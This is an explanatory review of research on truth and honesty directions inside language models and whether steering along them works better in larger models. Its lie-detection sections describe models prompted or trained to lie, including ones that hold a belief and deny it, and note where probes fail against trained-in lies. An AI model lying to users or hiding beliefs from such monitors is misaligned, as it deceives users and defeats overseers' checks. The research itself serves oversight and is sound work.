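# Truth and honesty directions in language models: does shifting them change outputs more in larger models?

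## What are truth and honesty directions, and how is their effect tested?

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers before it produces its next word. A truth direction is a direction in the space of those numbers along which true and false statements separate. An honesty direction separates cases where a model states what it believes from cases where it lies. Researchers can measure where a model's numbers fall along such a direction. To test the direction's effect, they shift the numbers along it while the model runs and check whether the answer changes. If this works better in larger models, it might help keep the strongest models truthful, but otherwise the directions may be useful for little beyond measurement.

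### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then passes the tokens through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new list for every token, called the token's activation at that layer. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) examined two models, including Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. The "7B" means that the model has seven billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Larger models usually have more layers and longer activations, so researchers have to find the direction separately in each model.

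Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer a layer does not overwrite what came before. It reads a running activation, the residual stream, and adds its own result. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the step for layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here Attn is the attention module, which carries information from one token's position to another. MLP is a small network that works on each position separately, and h′ is the stream after attention's output is added. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into probabilities for the next token. Because each module adds its output to the stream, a vector that a researcher adds at layer 15 is part of the input to layer 16, though it may not affect what layer 16 computes.

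An activation h of 4,096 numbers is a point in 4,096-dimensional space, and a direction d is a vector in the same space. Multiplying the matching entries of h and d and adding the products gives h·d, which measures how far h lies along d.

### Where the idea came from

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a truth direction without labels. They paired each yes–no question with both answers and searched for a direction that confidently classified one answer as true and the other as false. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, this method got 71.2% of questions right, against 67.2% for the models' own outputs. Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on activations from true and false statements and tested it on topics it had not seen, where its accuracy was 71% to 83% depending on the model. Their classifier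 was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so the result showed that the activations contained the information, but not that it lay along one direction. Both teams only read activations. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, noted that it was unknown whether the directions Burns and colleagues found had any causal role, then shifted activations along truthful directions while a model wrote its answers. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, extended both reading and shifting activations to honesty.

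Azaria and Mitchell suggest that a model trained only to predict text might have a truth direction because whether a statement is true helps predict what comes next. For example, after the sentence "The sun orbits the Earth", a remark about old misconceptions becomes more likely. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, reproduced the effect in a one-layer toy transformer. In its training data, true statements appeared alongside other true statements, and false alongside false. The model first memorized individual facts and only much later separated true from false along a line, which lowered its prediction error. This is some reason to expect later layers to use the direction, but they would use it to predict how a document continues, and a model can do that well while repeating the document's errors.

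### Truthfulness and honesty

*Truthful AI* (2021) defines an honest system as one that avoids asserting anything it does not believe, and a truthful system as one that avoids stating falsehoods. Suppose a model believes, from its training text, that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If it answers "Sydney" when a user asks for the capital, it is honest because the answer matches its belief, but it is not truthful because the capital is Canberra. A model that has the right belief but answers "Sydney" to please a user who insists on it is neither honest nor truthful.

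Measuring honesty requires a working definition of belief. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when it is under no pressure to lie. They ask a neutral question three times, with two further indirect questions for yes-or-no matters, and record "no belief" if the answers conflict. They also give the model a prompt that creates a reason to lie about the same fact, and count a lie if its response contradicts its belief. This leaves open whether models believe things in the human sense, but comparing models doesn't require an answer to that question.

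Truthfulness and honesty must be distinguished when comparing models of different sizes, because larger models know more and so can score higher on truthfulness without lying any less. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the accuracy of beliefs and −0.60 with honesty. Compute tends to rise with model size, but the two are not the same. TruthfulQA, the benchmark Li and colleagues used, does not separate truthfulness from honesty. Its 817 questions are written to invite common misconceptions, and a wrong answer may be an honest mistake or a departure from what the model knows. A higher score after an intervention therefore does not show which of the two the intervention fixed.

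### Finding a direction

One way to find a truth direction is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. The researcher collects activations h for statements known to be true or false, then fits a vector θ, the truth direction, so that σ(θ·h) is near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1.

The difference-in-means direction, also called mass-mean, needs no fitting:

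d = μ⁺ − μ⁻

where μ⁺ is the average activation over true statements and μ⁻ the average over false ones. The two methods can disagree, and Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explain how. Say that the statements also vary in some second feature, independently of truth, and that its direction is not at a right angle to the truth direction. The second feature then interferes with the sorting. Fitting rewards the probe for sorting and for nothing else, so the probe tilts to cancel the interference. The tilted vector sorts very well, yet it no longer points along the direction in which the model represents truth. In the difference of averages the second feature cancels out, so the vector stays put. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments the difference in means was usually the better direction for changing outputs, even where the methods sorted about equally well.

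Finding an honesty direction requires a different contrast, because a set of true and false sentences contains no lying. Zou and colleagues ran true statements through chat models twice, with the model instructed once to be honest and once to be dishonest. Chat models have gone through post-training, the stage after pretraining that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The researchers recorded activations at every token of the response, subtracted one run's activations from the other's, and took the direction along which the differences varied most. This direction distinguished honest from dishonest instructions in new examples more than 90% of the time.

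Such a direction might capture being told to lie rather than lying itself. Zou and colleagues therefore tested it on scenarios that gave the model an incentive to lie but no instruction to do so. In the cases they show, it still identified the lies, but it also responded to passages in which the model only discussed what would happen if it lied. The direction therefore corresponds only roughly to dishonesty. Marks and Tegmark studied whether simple factual statements are true, and explicitly excluded deception and obedience to requests for wrong answers. A result about one kind of direction does not necessarily apply to the other.

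### Why accurate reading does not prove use

A probe measures correlation, so even one that perfectly separates true statements from false ones shows only that the activations contain some feature that correlates with truth. There are at least two ways that feature could have no effect on the model's answer.

A probe meant to detect truth may instead detect something correlated with it, such as how likely the text is. In Marks and Tegmark's statements about Spanish words, truth had a correlation of 0.95 with the probability Llama-2-70B gave to the text, so a probe for likely text would have seemed to detect truth. When they added "not" to the statements, the correlation fell to −0.89, which is why they included negated statements in their tests.

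A probe may also detect information that really is about truth but that no later layer uses. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a similar case that doesn't involve truth. Probes recovered the relation between two noun phrases in a sentence pair from nearly every location examined, but interventions showed that only a few of those locations affected the output. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) covers similar evidence from experiments in which removing a property that probes detected accurately did not always reduce performance much. Zou and colleagues likewise found that a direction for how desirable a situation is could be used to classify situations very accurately, but shifting it hardly changed the model's output.

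To find out whether the model uses a direction, then, someone has to change the activation and look at the output.

### Steering, ablation and patching

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model runs:

h′ = h + αd

The number α sets the strength of the intervention, and a negative α reverses the shift. It is best to state strength as a fraction of the activation's length, because a shift that is large in one model may be small in another. Marks and Tegmark scaled d so that, as measured by the probe, adding it once turns the average false statement into the average true one. Li and colleagues applied their shift inside selected attention heads, the parallel units of the attention module, at every token of the answer. Zou and colleagues asked a model to name the world's highest mountain. Subtracting the honesty direction made the model lie, and adding it made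 the model answer Everest even when it had been told to lie.

If steering changes the output in the expected way, moving along the direction is enough to produce the change, but the model may not normally produce its answers that way. Barez and colleagues treat successful steering only as evidence of causal influence, because steering can affect several features at once or work through a route that the model doesn't ordinarily take.

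Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction and leaves everything else alone:

h′ = h − ((h·d) / (d·d)) d

After this step h′·d is zero, so the activation has no component along d. If the model's answers no longer distinguish true statements from false ones, those answers depended on the direction. A null result is harder to interpret, because the same information may also be represented elsewhere in the model. Li and colleagues saw signs of this when they fitted a second probe at a right angle to the first and it still performed better than chance. Removing one direction would have left that second signal in place. Removal can also damage other concepts that share the direction, in which case a drop in performance has little to do with truth.

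Activation patching replaces an activation from one run with the matching activation from another. Marks and Tegmark gave Llama-2-13B a prompt ending in the false claim that Chicago is in Canada and asked for a verdict, TRUE or FALSE. They ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the claim true, and stored the activations. They then reran the Chicago prompt once for each token and layer, replacing only that activation with the stored one, and recorded how far the verdict moved towards TRUE.

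Swapping activations affected the output at three places in the prompt. The activation over the city's name probably represented the city itself, and the one at the end of the prompt already held the chosen verdict. Marks and Tegmark inferred that the model represents whether the statement is true at the end of the statement and its full stop, and they steered there. Patching is good at finding where information is, but it doesn't show which direction holds it, because a whole activation carries everything that differs between the two runs.

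A narrower version swaps only the component along d. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this test can mislead. The vector d may combine two unrelated directions. Activations along the first differ between the inputs but have no downstream effect, while the second affects the output but is unrelated to the difference between the inputs. Patching along d then changes the answer, which wrongly suggests that the model was already using d.

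The result of a swap also depends on whether it corrupts part of a working run or restores part of a corrupted one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the example of an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the next position, and a later neuron uses the copy. Corrupting either part breaks the completion, so both are necessary. But when the input is random words, restoring the neuron's output alone is enough to bring "Prize" back. A part that is sufficient may not be the only one, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects to papers that conclude "this is the mechanism" from "changing this changes the answer".

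### What a stronger effect in larger models could mean

The claim that these interventions work better in larger models could mean several things, and an experiment may support one without testing the others.

The question of whether shifting a direction changes outputs more in larger models could be about the largest effect researchers can achieve. For each model, they use the best direction, layer and strength they can find, then compare how far the output moves across models. A common scale is the normalized indirect effect, which is the share of the gap between a model's outputs on true and false statements that the intervention closes.

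A larger effect could mean that the same direction works on more prompts and topics. The average effect doesn't show this, because a direction that flips the verdict on half the prompts and does nothing to the other half can have the same average as one that shifts the verdict halfway on every prompt. Only the second is dependable across prompts, and even it might never change a final answer.

The question could also be about how easy a working direction is to find. Suppose almost any reasonable probe yields a usable direction in a 70B model, but only one combination of training statements, method and layer yields one in a 7B model. The largest effects might be the same in both models, but someone who tried a single recipe on both would probably report that the intervention works only in the large one. A failure in a small model can therefore mean either that the model doesn't use such a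 direction or that nobody has searched thoroughly enough to find it.

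## Is truth easier to read inside larger models?

Experiments that only read activations can check whether a small model has a truth direction to shift. They mostly find that truth is easier to read in larger models, but there are exceptions, and the broadest study compares models by capability, which is only an indirect measure of size.

### Number comparisons at 7B, 13B and 70B

Marks and Tegmark compared three sizes of LLaMA-2 on statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", along with matching statements that use "smaller". They recorded the activation at the closing full stop and plotted it with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The method doesn't use truth labels, so if true and false statements separate in the plot, the difference between them must be one of the largest in the activations.

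In the 7B model, statements grouped by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty", and not by whether they were true. In the 13B model, true and false statements separated, but the direction that led from false to true for "larger than" statements led from true to false for "smaller than" statements. In the 70B model, one direction led from false to true for both.

We'd expect opposite directions from a model that represents something simpler than truth. Suppose its activations mostly record whether the first number is bigger. "Sixty-one is larger than fifty-two" is true and "Sixty-one is smaller than fifty-two" is false, but the first number is bigger in both, so both fall at the same end of the direction. That end then holds the true "larger than" statements and the false "smaller than" ones. A common direction requires a feature that correlates with truth in both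 sets, so Marks and Tegmark infer that larger models represent more abstract concepts, possibly including truth.

However, the plots show only what varies most, and the 13B model could also have a common truth direction that is too faint to stand out. Probes can pick up fainter signals, so Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on one topic and tested them on others. With each of three training methods, probes trained only on number comparisons correctly labelled more than 95% of statements about Spanish words in both the 13B and 70B models. So the 13B model did contain something that carried over between very different topics, despite the opposite directions in its plot.

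Transfer was weaker in the 7B model, the smallest one. The difference-in-means direction also did worse than the other probes there, but roughly matched them in the larger models. Steering the 7B model with this direction therefore means using one that transfers less well.

To check that the probes weren't just detecting likely text, Marks and Tegmark trained other probes on passages that made no factual claim and ended in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. These probes did well on the Spanish statements but worse than chance on sets where true text tends to be unlikely, such as negated statements about cities. (After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70B model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country.) So the activations contain information about truth beyond how likely the text is. But the statements were all simple and uncontroversial, so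 a direction that tracks whether a statement is commonly believed would have passed the same tests.

### Layers and knowledge as rival explanations

Marks and Tegmark saw a similar progression across the layers of the 13B model. In early layers, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was opposite to the one for their negations. The two directions were at right angles some layers later and eventually lined up. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found the same progression in Llama-3.1-8B by training a probe at every layer. Between layers 4 and 10, probes trained on plain statements about cities mislabelled almost all the negated ones, calling true statements false and false ones true. By the middle layers, probes trained the same way classified both kinds correctly.

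So an apparent effect of model size may partly come from reading the models at different points in their computation. Marks and Tegmark say their plots looked much the same across the middle layers, which is some evidence against this. But an 8B model can clearly form a common direction for plain and negated statements, so doing so does not always require 70 billion parameters.

A small model could also seem to have a poor truth direction simply because it doesn't know the facts in the test. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), which examines small models, compares a probe that can use the whole activation with one restricted to a single axis. The larger the share of facts the model can't produce, the further the single-axis probe falls behind. Marks and Tegmark chose easy statements to limit the effect of missing knowledge, but they did not restrict the comparison to facts that all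 three models were shown to know.

Even where a common direction exists, it may apply to only a narrow range of statements. Poulis and colleagues tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. Probes trained on these statements reached an AUC of 0.82 (AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing). Probes trained on lists of two cities reached only 0.57 on the five-city lists. Similar failures occurred with multi-step arithmetic. The models had 2B to 9B parameters, and it would be useful to know whether a 70B model has a direction that covers both counting and recall.

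### TruthfulQA: reading against answering

Zou and colleagues tested whether activations reveal the right answer when the model's output does not. They used the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, in which one of the listed answers is correct. The standard method scores the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. Their reading method instead gives the model each answer with a prompt about how truthful it is, then measures how far the activation lies along a truth direction. They found that direction using three small sets of examples, and chose the layer using a few more examples, except in one case where they reused the same ones.

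For comparison, they asked the model to rate each answer's truthfulness in words, without using its activations. The table gives accuracy in percent, with ranges covering the three sets of examples.

| LLaMA-2-Chat | Answer probabilities | Rating in words | Reading, layer chosen beforehand | Reading, best layer in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.0 | 32.2 | 55.0–58.9 | 58.3–59.8 |
| 13B | 35.9 | 50.3 | 49.6–54.2 | 55.5–64.2 |
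| 70B | 29.9 | 59.2 | 65.9–69.8 | 68.1–71.0 |

The 70B model has the best readings and the worst answer probabilities. With the best set of examples, the gap between the two is 28 points at 7B, 18 at 13B and 40 at 70B. Zou and colleagues conclude that larger models have a better internal representation of truth, and that much of their poor standard score comes from answers that depart from that representation.

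Truth is harder to read in the 13B model than in the 7B model with all three sets of examples, so the rise with size is not steady. Choosing the wrong layer may explain part of this dip. With the best layer chosen in hindsight, the dip disappears for one set, where the 13B model reaches 64.2% and the 7B model 59.8%, although the 13B result varied a lot between runs. For the other two sets, the 7B model stays about three points ahead. With only three model sizes, this dip makes any trend on this benchmark doubtful.

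On five other question-answering benchmarks, readings from the base LLaMA-2 models became more accurate with each increase in model size. Averaging Zou and colleagues' figures gives 59% at 7B, 68% at 13B and 76% at 70B. The models' ordinary answers also improved, from 57% to 62% to 68%, so much of the rise probably reflects greater knowledge. But the gap in accuracy between the readings and the answers also grew, from about 3 points to about 9.

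The column of ratings in words complicates the idea of hidden knowledge. The reading differs from the standard score in two ways, because it uses the activations instead of the output and also follows a prompt about truthfulness. Ratings in words change the prompt but still use the output. This hardly helps for the 7B model, where reading the activations adds more than 26 points. For the 70B model, asking about truthfulness accounts for 29 of the 40 points by itself. On this benchmark, then, truth is easier to read from the activations of larger models, but asking those models about truthfulness also works much better.

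### Detecting lies across 31 models

TruthfulQA mixes lies with honest mistakes. A cleaner test uses only questions the model can answer. In *Did you lie?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) ran such a test on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They kept the trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then asked them again under prompts that encouraged honesty or induced lying, through pressure, role-play or direct instruction.

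They compared four lie detectors, two of which read activations. The Apollo probe averages its score over the tokens of the model's answer. The Did-You-Lie probe adds a follow-up question about whether the model lied and reads the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer. The Unrelated Questions detector uses only the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" on 50 questions unrelated to the lie. The last detector is a separate language model that judges the written reasoning and the answer.

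All four tended to be more accurate on more capable models. Their accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.41 to 0.71 with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general score of model capability. But capability is only loosely related to size. Llama-3.3-70B scores 14 on that index, the same as Qwen3-4B, a newer model with about a seventeenth of the parameters.

Within a model family, where size is the main difference, probe accuracy does not consistently rise with size. Cooney and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies a probe detects and the share of honest answers it labels honest. Chance is 0.5. On Qwen3 models, the Apollo probe scored 0.64 at 4B, 0.74 at 8B, 0.87 at 14B and 0.74 at 32B. On the Gemma 4 models, the same probe improved steadily from 0.79 in the smallest to 0.95 at 31B, but the Did-You-Lie probe had its worst result, 0.68, on the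 31B model.

The two detectors that don't read activations also got better, so the improvement may simply come from more capable models lying in a more recognizable way.

Other studies find the sharpest improvement among very small models. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and Socha (2025) trained probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones in models from 1.5B to 14B. The probes scored at chance in the 1.5B models and 70–80% in models above 7B. They exceeded 90% in versions of the larger models trained to reason, a gain about as large as some increases in size bring. By contrast, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports an AUC above 0.98 at every size. Scores still tended to rise with size, but the test was too easy to show much difference.

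### Hidden beliefs

Cooney and colleagues used prompts to induce the lies in all their scaling tests. They also trained 13 versions of two 27B Qwen models to hold a belief and deny it. One version treats the user as a woman and uses feminine forms when it translates into French, but says it doesn't know the user's gender. The researchers kept only lies where the belief appeared in the model's written reasoning.

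Median balanced accuracy at detecting lies fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for the Apollo probe, from 0.81 to 0.65 for Did-You-Lie and from 0.85 to 0.50 for Unrelated Questions. The judge that reads the reasoning still scored 0.82, but the way the lies were selected favoured it.

The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. When the researchers put the gender belief in a prompt instead of training it into the models, the Apollo probe was still at chance, so it never generalized to this kind of lie. Did-You-Lie scored 0.85 with the prompt, which suggests that training caused its failure. On the trained models, both probes still tended to rank lies above honest answers, each with an AUC of 0.75, but the cutoff set on ordinary text no longer separated lies from honest answers well.

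In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a much larger and more varied set of falsehoods and tested them on seven of these hidden-belief models plus one of their own. The AUC was between 0.90 and nearly 1 on five of the eight, so the low scores in the earlier study were partly due to weak probes. In a separate test on agents pursuing hidden tasks, every kind of probe did far worse on the smallest model in each family. Neither study varied model size for the trained-in beliefs, so nobody has shown that those beliefs become easier to read as models grow.

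### What better reading predicts for steering

If the pattern in Marks and Tegmark's plots holds generally, one steering direction should work on more topics in a larger model. In the 7B model, a direction taken from "larger than" statements might mostly change how the model represents particular number words. A direction found the same way in the 13B model might push "smaller than" statements towards false, while one from the 70B model should push both kinds of statement towards true.

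On TruthfulQA, the gap between readings and answers is largest at 70B, which suggests that steering could help that model most if it brought the answers into line with the readings. Zou and colleagues steered only the 7B and 13B models on this benchmark, so their results can't confirm this.

A larger model could be easier to read and steer, but less affected by ablating a single direction. Boxo and colleagues repeatedly found a direction that encodes deception, removed it and looked for another. They counted about 20 such directions in Qwen 3B and nearly 100 in Qwen 14B. Larger models have longer activation vectors, with more room for such directions, which may explain part of the increase. Whatever the cause, removing one direction from the larger model would leave more of the information in place.

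*From Directions to Cones* (2025) links reading and steering more directly. It tested Gemma and Qwen models from 1.5B to 7B, and in the smaller ones, true and false were less clearly separated and interventions were less successful. This fits the idea that steering works better along a clearer direction, but smaller models are also worse at many other things, and the paper tested no models above 7B.

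A detector can be very accurate without yielding a single vector that someone could add to the residual stream. Cooney and colleagues considered small neural networks as well as linear probes when they tuned their detectors, and some of Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes combine many layers and tokens. Reading scores also don't measure how far an activation has to move before the answer changes, and that distance could differ between two models in which truth is equally easy to read.

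## How can the effect be compared between small and large models?

To compare a direction's effect in two models, researchers have to shift both by an equivalent amount, and it isn't obvious what counts as equivalent. Activation vectors may be much longer in one model than in the other, and the best layer for steering may differ too. A comparison that ignores these differences can show the effect rising or falling with model size only because of how it was measured. The clearest evidence of this problem comes from studies that steered refusal, named concepts and simple tasks rather than truth or honesty. Their trends may not apply to truth and honesty directions, but experiments on truth use the same operations and can have the same measurement problems.

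### Opposite trends in Llama 2 and Pythia

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered the 7B, 13B and 70B chat models towards and away from refusing harmful requests. Each of their questions offered two answers, one that refused and one that complied. They averaged the difference between the activations for the two answers, then added or subtracted this vector at one layer at a time. For each model they recorded the largest change in how often it chose to refuse. The change shrank as the models grew, and they fitted a curve to it:

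y = 0.081 + 2.4·exp(−0.42x)

Here y is the peak effect and x is the number of parameters in billions. The curve gives about 0.21 at 7B, 0.09 at 13B and 0.08 at 70B. Nearly all the decline falls between 7B and 13B, even though the 70B model is about five times larger than the 13B one. The exponential shape isn't evidence of a law, because an exponential curve with three free parameters, like this one, can pass exactly through any three falling points.

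Ali and colleagues suspect that larger models "drown out" the vector because more computation follows it. They didn't test this, although other researchers have seen some models recover from steering midway through a response. Another possible explanation is that the larger models may have received a smaller push relative to their activations, because Ali and colleagues based the vector's length on the average length of the refusal vectors, not on the length of the activations.

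Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, reports that steerability increased with size across five Pythia models from 160M to 6.9B parameters. The test used 23 families of prompts, each with two possible answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia". Billa counted 5 of the 23 families as steerable in the smallest model and 9 in the largest.

However, Billa labeled families "steerable" by reading the model's activations, not by testing whether steering worked. Billa converted activations from earlier layers straight into token probabilities, a technique called the logit lens. A family counted as steerable if, at some layer, this gave the right answer for more than a tenth of the prompts. That accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the actual effect of steering in the 6.9B model but only 0.42 in the 160M model, so the number of steerable families is a poor guide to steering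 in the smallest model.

Billa also measured the effect directly, as the rise in one answer's probability after steering towards it. The average rise was 0.011 at 160M, 0.038 at 410M, 0.022 at 1B, 0.030 at 2.8B and 0.037 at 6.9B. The rise at 6.9B was more than three times that at 160M, but slightly smaller than that at 410M, so without the smallest model there would be no overall increase with model size.

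A third comparison also favours the smaller model. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, steered OLMo-2 models at 7B and 32B towards four faults, including hallucination and sycophancy, using four methods of finding the vector. They gave the responses a combined score for steering success, coherence and variety. The 7B model did significantly better in 8 of the 16 pairings of fault and method, and the 32B model in 2. They tried the same ten coefficients in both models without scaling them to the activations, and they steered at every layer, so a model with more layers was also steered more times. They call the earlier evidence on size contradictory and limit their own finding to this pair of models.

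### One coefficient, different pushes

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) looked for measurement errors that could create such trends. They examined 17 models from 0.6B to 72B parameters, and the closest comparison was among five Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B. Their direction for Paris was the difference in mean activations between sentences about Paris and neutral sentences. They added this direction while the model processed neutral prompts and checked whether words such as "Eiffel" became more likely.

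They first multiplied each raw difference vector by the same coefficient, added it at a fixed layer, and recorded the probability of the concept's first token. Measured this way, the effect grew with every increase in model size from 0.6B to 14B parameters, which made steerability seem to emerge in larger models.

But among the Qwen3 models, the same coefficient could produce a push 2.25 times as large in one model as in another. Adding the raw vector once moved the activation by between 0.12 and 0.27 of its own length, with no regular relation to model size. Even a smaller difference can ruin the output. When Wu and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for an everyday story, a push of 0.2 along the Paris direction moved the story to a Paris street. A push of 0.35, only 1.75 times as large, made the model write "Parisian" repeatedly.

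The mismatch can be far worse between model families. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) covers steering with sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many separate features. The feature values were about 160 times larger in Gemma-3-1B than in GPT-2 or Pythia-70M, so a strength that worked in those two models could have no effect in Gemma. Anyone who compared Pythia-70M with Gemma-3-1B at that strength would wrongly conclude that the larger model couldn't be steered.

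Wu and colleagues corrected the push with this rule:

h′ = h + c‖h‖ d/‖d‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the activation and ‖d‖ is the length of the difference vector. Dividing d by its length leaves only its direction, so the push is c times as long as the activation. With c = 0.2, an activation of length 100 moves by 20, and one of length 400 moves by 80. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses the same kind of rule to compare three models, because a fixed coefficient could be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another.

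Even so, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that pushes of equal relative length may not have equal effects on later computation. If every activation in one model shares a large component unrelated to truth, the activations will be long, but those for true and false statements may lie close together, so a push of a fifth of the activation's length could overshoot. Marks and Tegmark avoided this by scaling their push to the gap between the average activations for false and true statements. But that push may be a different share of the activation's length in each model. It would be best to report the push relative to both the activation's length and the gap.

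### Why strength and layer need tuning

In the audit by Wu and colleagues, the effect rose with the strength of the shift, peaked and then fell. The peak came at different strengths in different models.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain this with a simplified model. Before a language model produces probabilities, it gives every possible next token z a score. In the simplified model, steering with strength α adds α·m(z) to that score, where m(z) is how much the vector favours the token. Converting the scores into probabilities p(z) then gives

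d log p(z)/dα = m(z) − m̄(α)

where m̄(α) is the average of m over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token becomes more likely only while the vector favours it more than this average. As α grows, the most favoured tokens take up more of the probability, which raises the average. Eventually the average overtakes every token except the most favoured ones, and the probabilities of the others fall, even if they belong to the target concept. The concept's total probability instead follows an S-shaped curve. Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked their predictions on eleven language models.

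Suppose two models have the same peak effect, but the small one reaches it at c = 0.2 and the large one at c = 0.4. Testing both at 0.2 would show a larger effect in the small model, and testing both at 0.4 would show a larger effect in the large one, even though their peak effects are equal.

The choice of layer can mislead in the same way. Wu and colleagues also tried the corrected rule with c = 1 at a fixed layer, two-thirds of the way through each model. They counted the concepts that passed three tests. The concept's direction had to favour its own words over those of a paired concept, such as Paris over Tokyo. The paired concept's direction had to do the reverse, and random directions had to have no such effect. Half the concepts passed in the smallest model, but only a quarter did in the largest. This apparent collapse occurred in the same five models that had shown a rise under the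 other procedure.

They then chose the layer and strength separately for each model. They tried all 15 combinations of three layers and five strengths on 18 of the 24 concepts, then scored the best combination on the other six. They repeated this with different groups until they had scored every concept. Scoring on new concepts matters because the best of 15 combinations will look good partly by luck on the concepts used to choose it. All five models did best at the deepest of the three layers, about 0.8 of the way through the model, so some might have done better at a later layer.

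| Qwen3 model | Concepts passing, fixed layer and strength | Concepts passing, tuned layer and strength | Average effect, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 50% | 71% | 9.4 |
| 1.7B | 88% | 100% | 17.2 |
| 4B | 25% | 79% | 6.9 |
| 8B | 50% | 79% | 13.2 |
| 14B | 25% | 75% | 13.1 |

The last column shows how much steering raised the log probability of the concept's words relative to the words of its paired concept. The fixed and tuned results come from different procedures, so the two percentages in each row aren't strictly comparable.

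### What the corrected slope can rule out

With these corrections, Wu and colleagues found that the effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling of model size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to +0.73. The interval includes zero, so they report no significant trend.

That result does not rule out a trend. Over the roughly 4.5 doublings from 0.6B to 14B, the interval runs from a fall of about 0.5 to a rise of about 3.3, and the average effect across the five models is about 12. Steerability could therefore have grown by more than a quarter without the test detecting it. Wu and colleagues estimate that ruling out a slope of 0.3 would require three to four times as many concepts or models.

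The interval is probably also too narrow, because it reflects how much the effect varies between concepts but not how much it might vary between training runs. The effect was 17.2 in the 1.7B model and only 6.9 in the 4B model, a far bigger difference than the slope predicts. With just five models, adding a sixth could change the slope considerably.

The original rise was not necessarily an artifact. Wu and colleagues say that it disappears if they correct any one of three things: the units of strength, the measure of the effect, or the choice of layer and strength. But when they changed only the measure, the slope was +0.22 with an interval from −0.02 to +0.62, which barely includes zero. Their audit shows that the simple procedure can't establish a trend, but it doesn't show that the trend was false.

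A large enough push in any direction can disturb a model's output, so researchers test random directions to show that the chosen one does something others don't. Random directions may be too easy a comparison. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports tests of function vectors, which make a model perform a task without showing it examples. In a Llama model, the vector for the right task had a normalized effect of 0.82, while four other directions of equal length reached at most 0.09. In a Qwen model, the right vector reached 0.54 and a random one 0.18, but three other structured directions reached 0.61 to 0.67. A random control alone would have made the Qwen result look specific to the task. For a truth direction, a harder control would be a direction for something else that correlates with truth, such as how likely the text is.

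Wu and colleagues also found that steering had significant effects in all five models from 24B to 72B. But they searched fewer layers and steering strengths in these models, so the effect sizes are hard to compare with those in smaller models. For example, the effect was 11.0 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4.5 in Llama-3.1-70B. That might be a real decline, or the coarser search may have missed the best setting for the larger model.

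### Differences between model families

The effect can differ as much between models of about the same size as between a small and a large one. In the same audit, the tuned effect was 7.0 in Ministral-8B, 11.0 in Llama-3.1-8B, 13.2 in Qwen3-8B and 21.0 in Gemma-2-9B. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) compared four chat models of 7B to 8B on seven behaviours, such as sycophancy and refusal. With the settings Raj selected, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 0.17 in Llama 2 and 0.16 in Mistral, but only 0.09 in Llama 3.1 and 0.08 in Qwen2.5. The best layers were 35% to 52% of the way through the two Llama models and Mistral, but 63% to 70% of the way through Qwen2.5, so steering every model at its middle layer would have put Qwen2.5 at a disadvantage.

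*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5B to 70B parameters. One of the methods, DoLa, aims to make answers more factual, though none of the three used a truth direction. DoLa compares the model's final predictions with those from an earlier layer and favours tokens whose probability has grown. On multiple-choice TruthfulQA, it raised the accuracy of the original Llama 7B from 26% to 32% but lowered that of Llama 2 70B from 37% to 34%.

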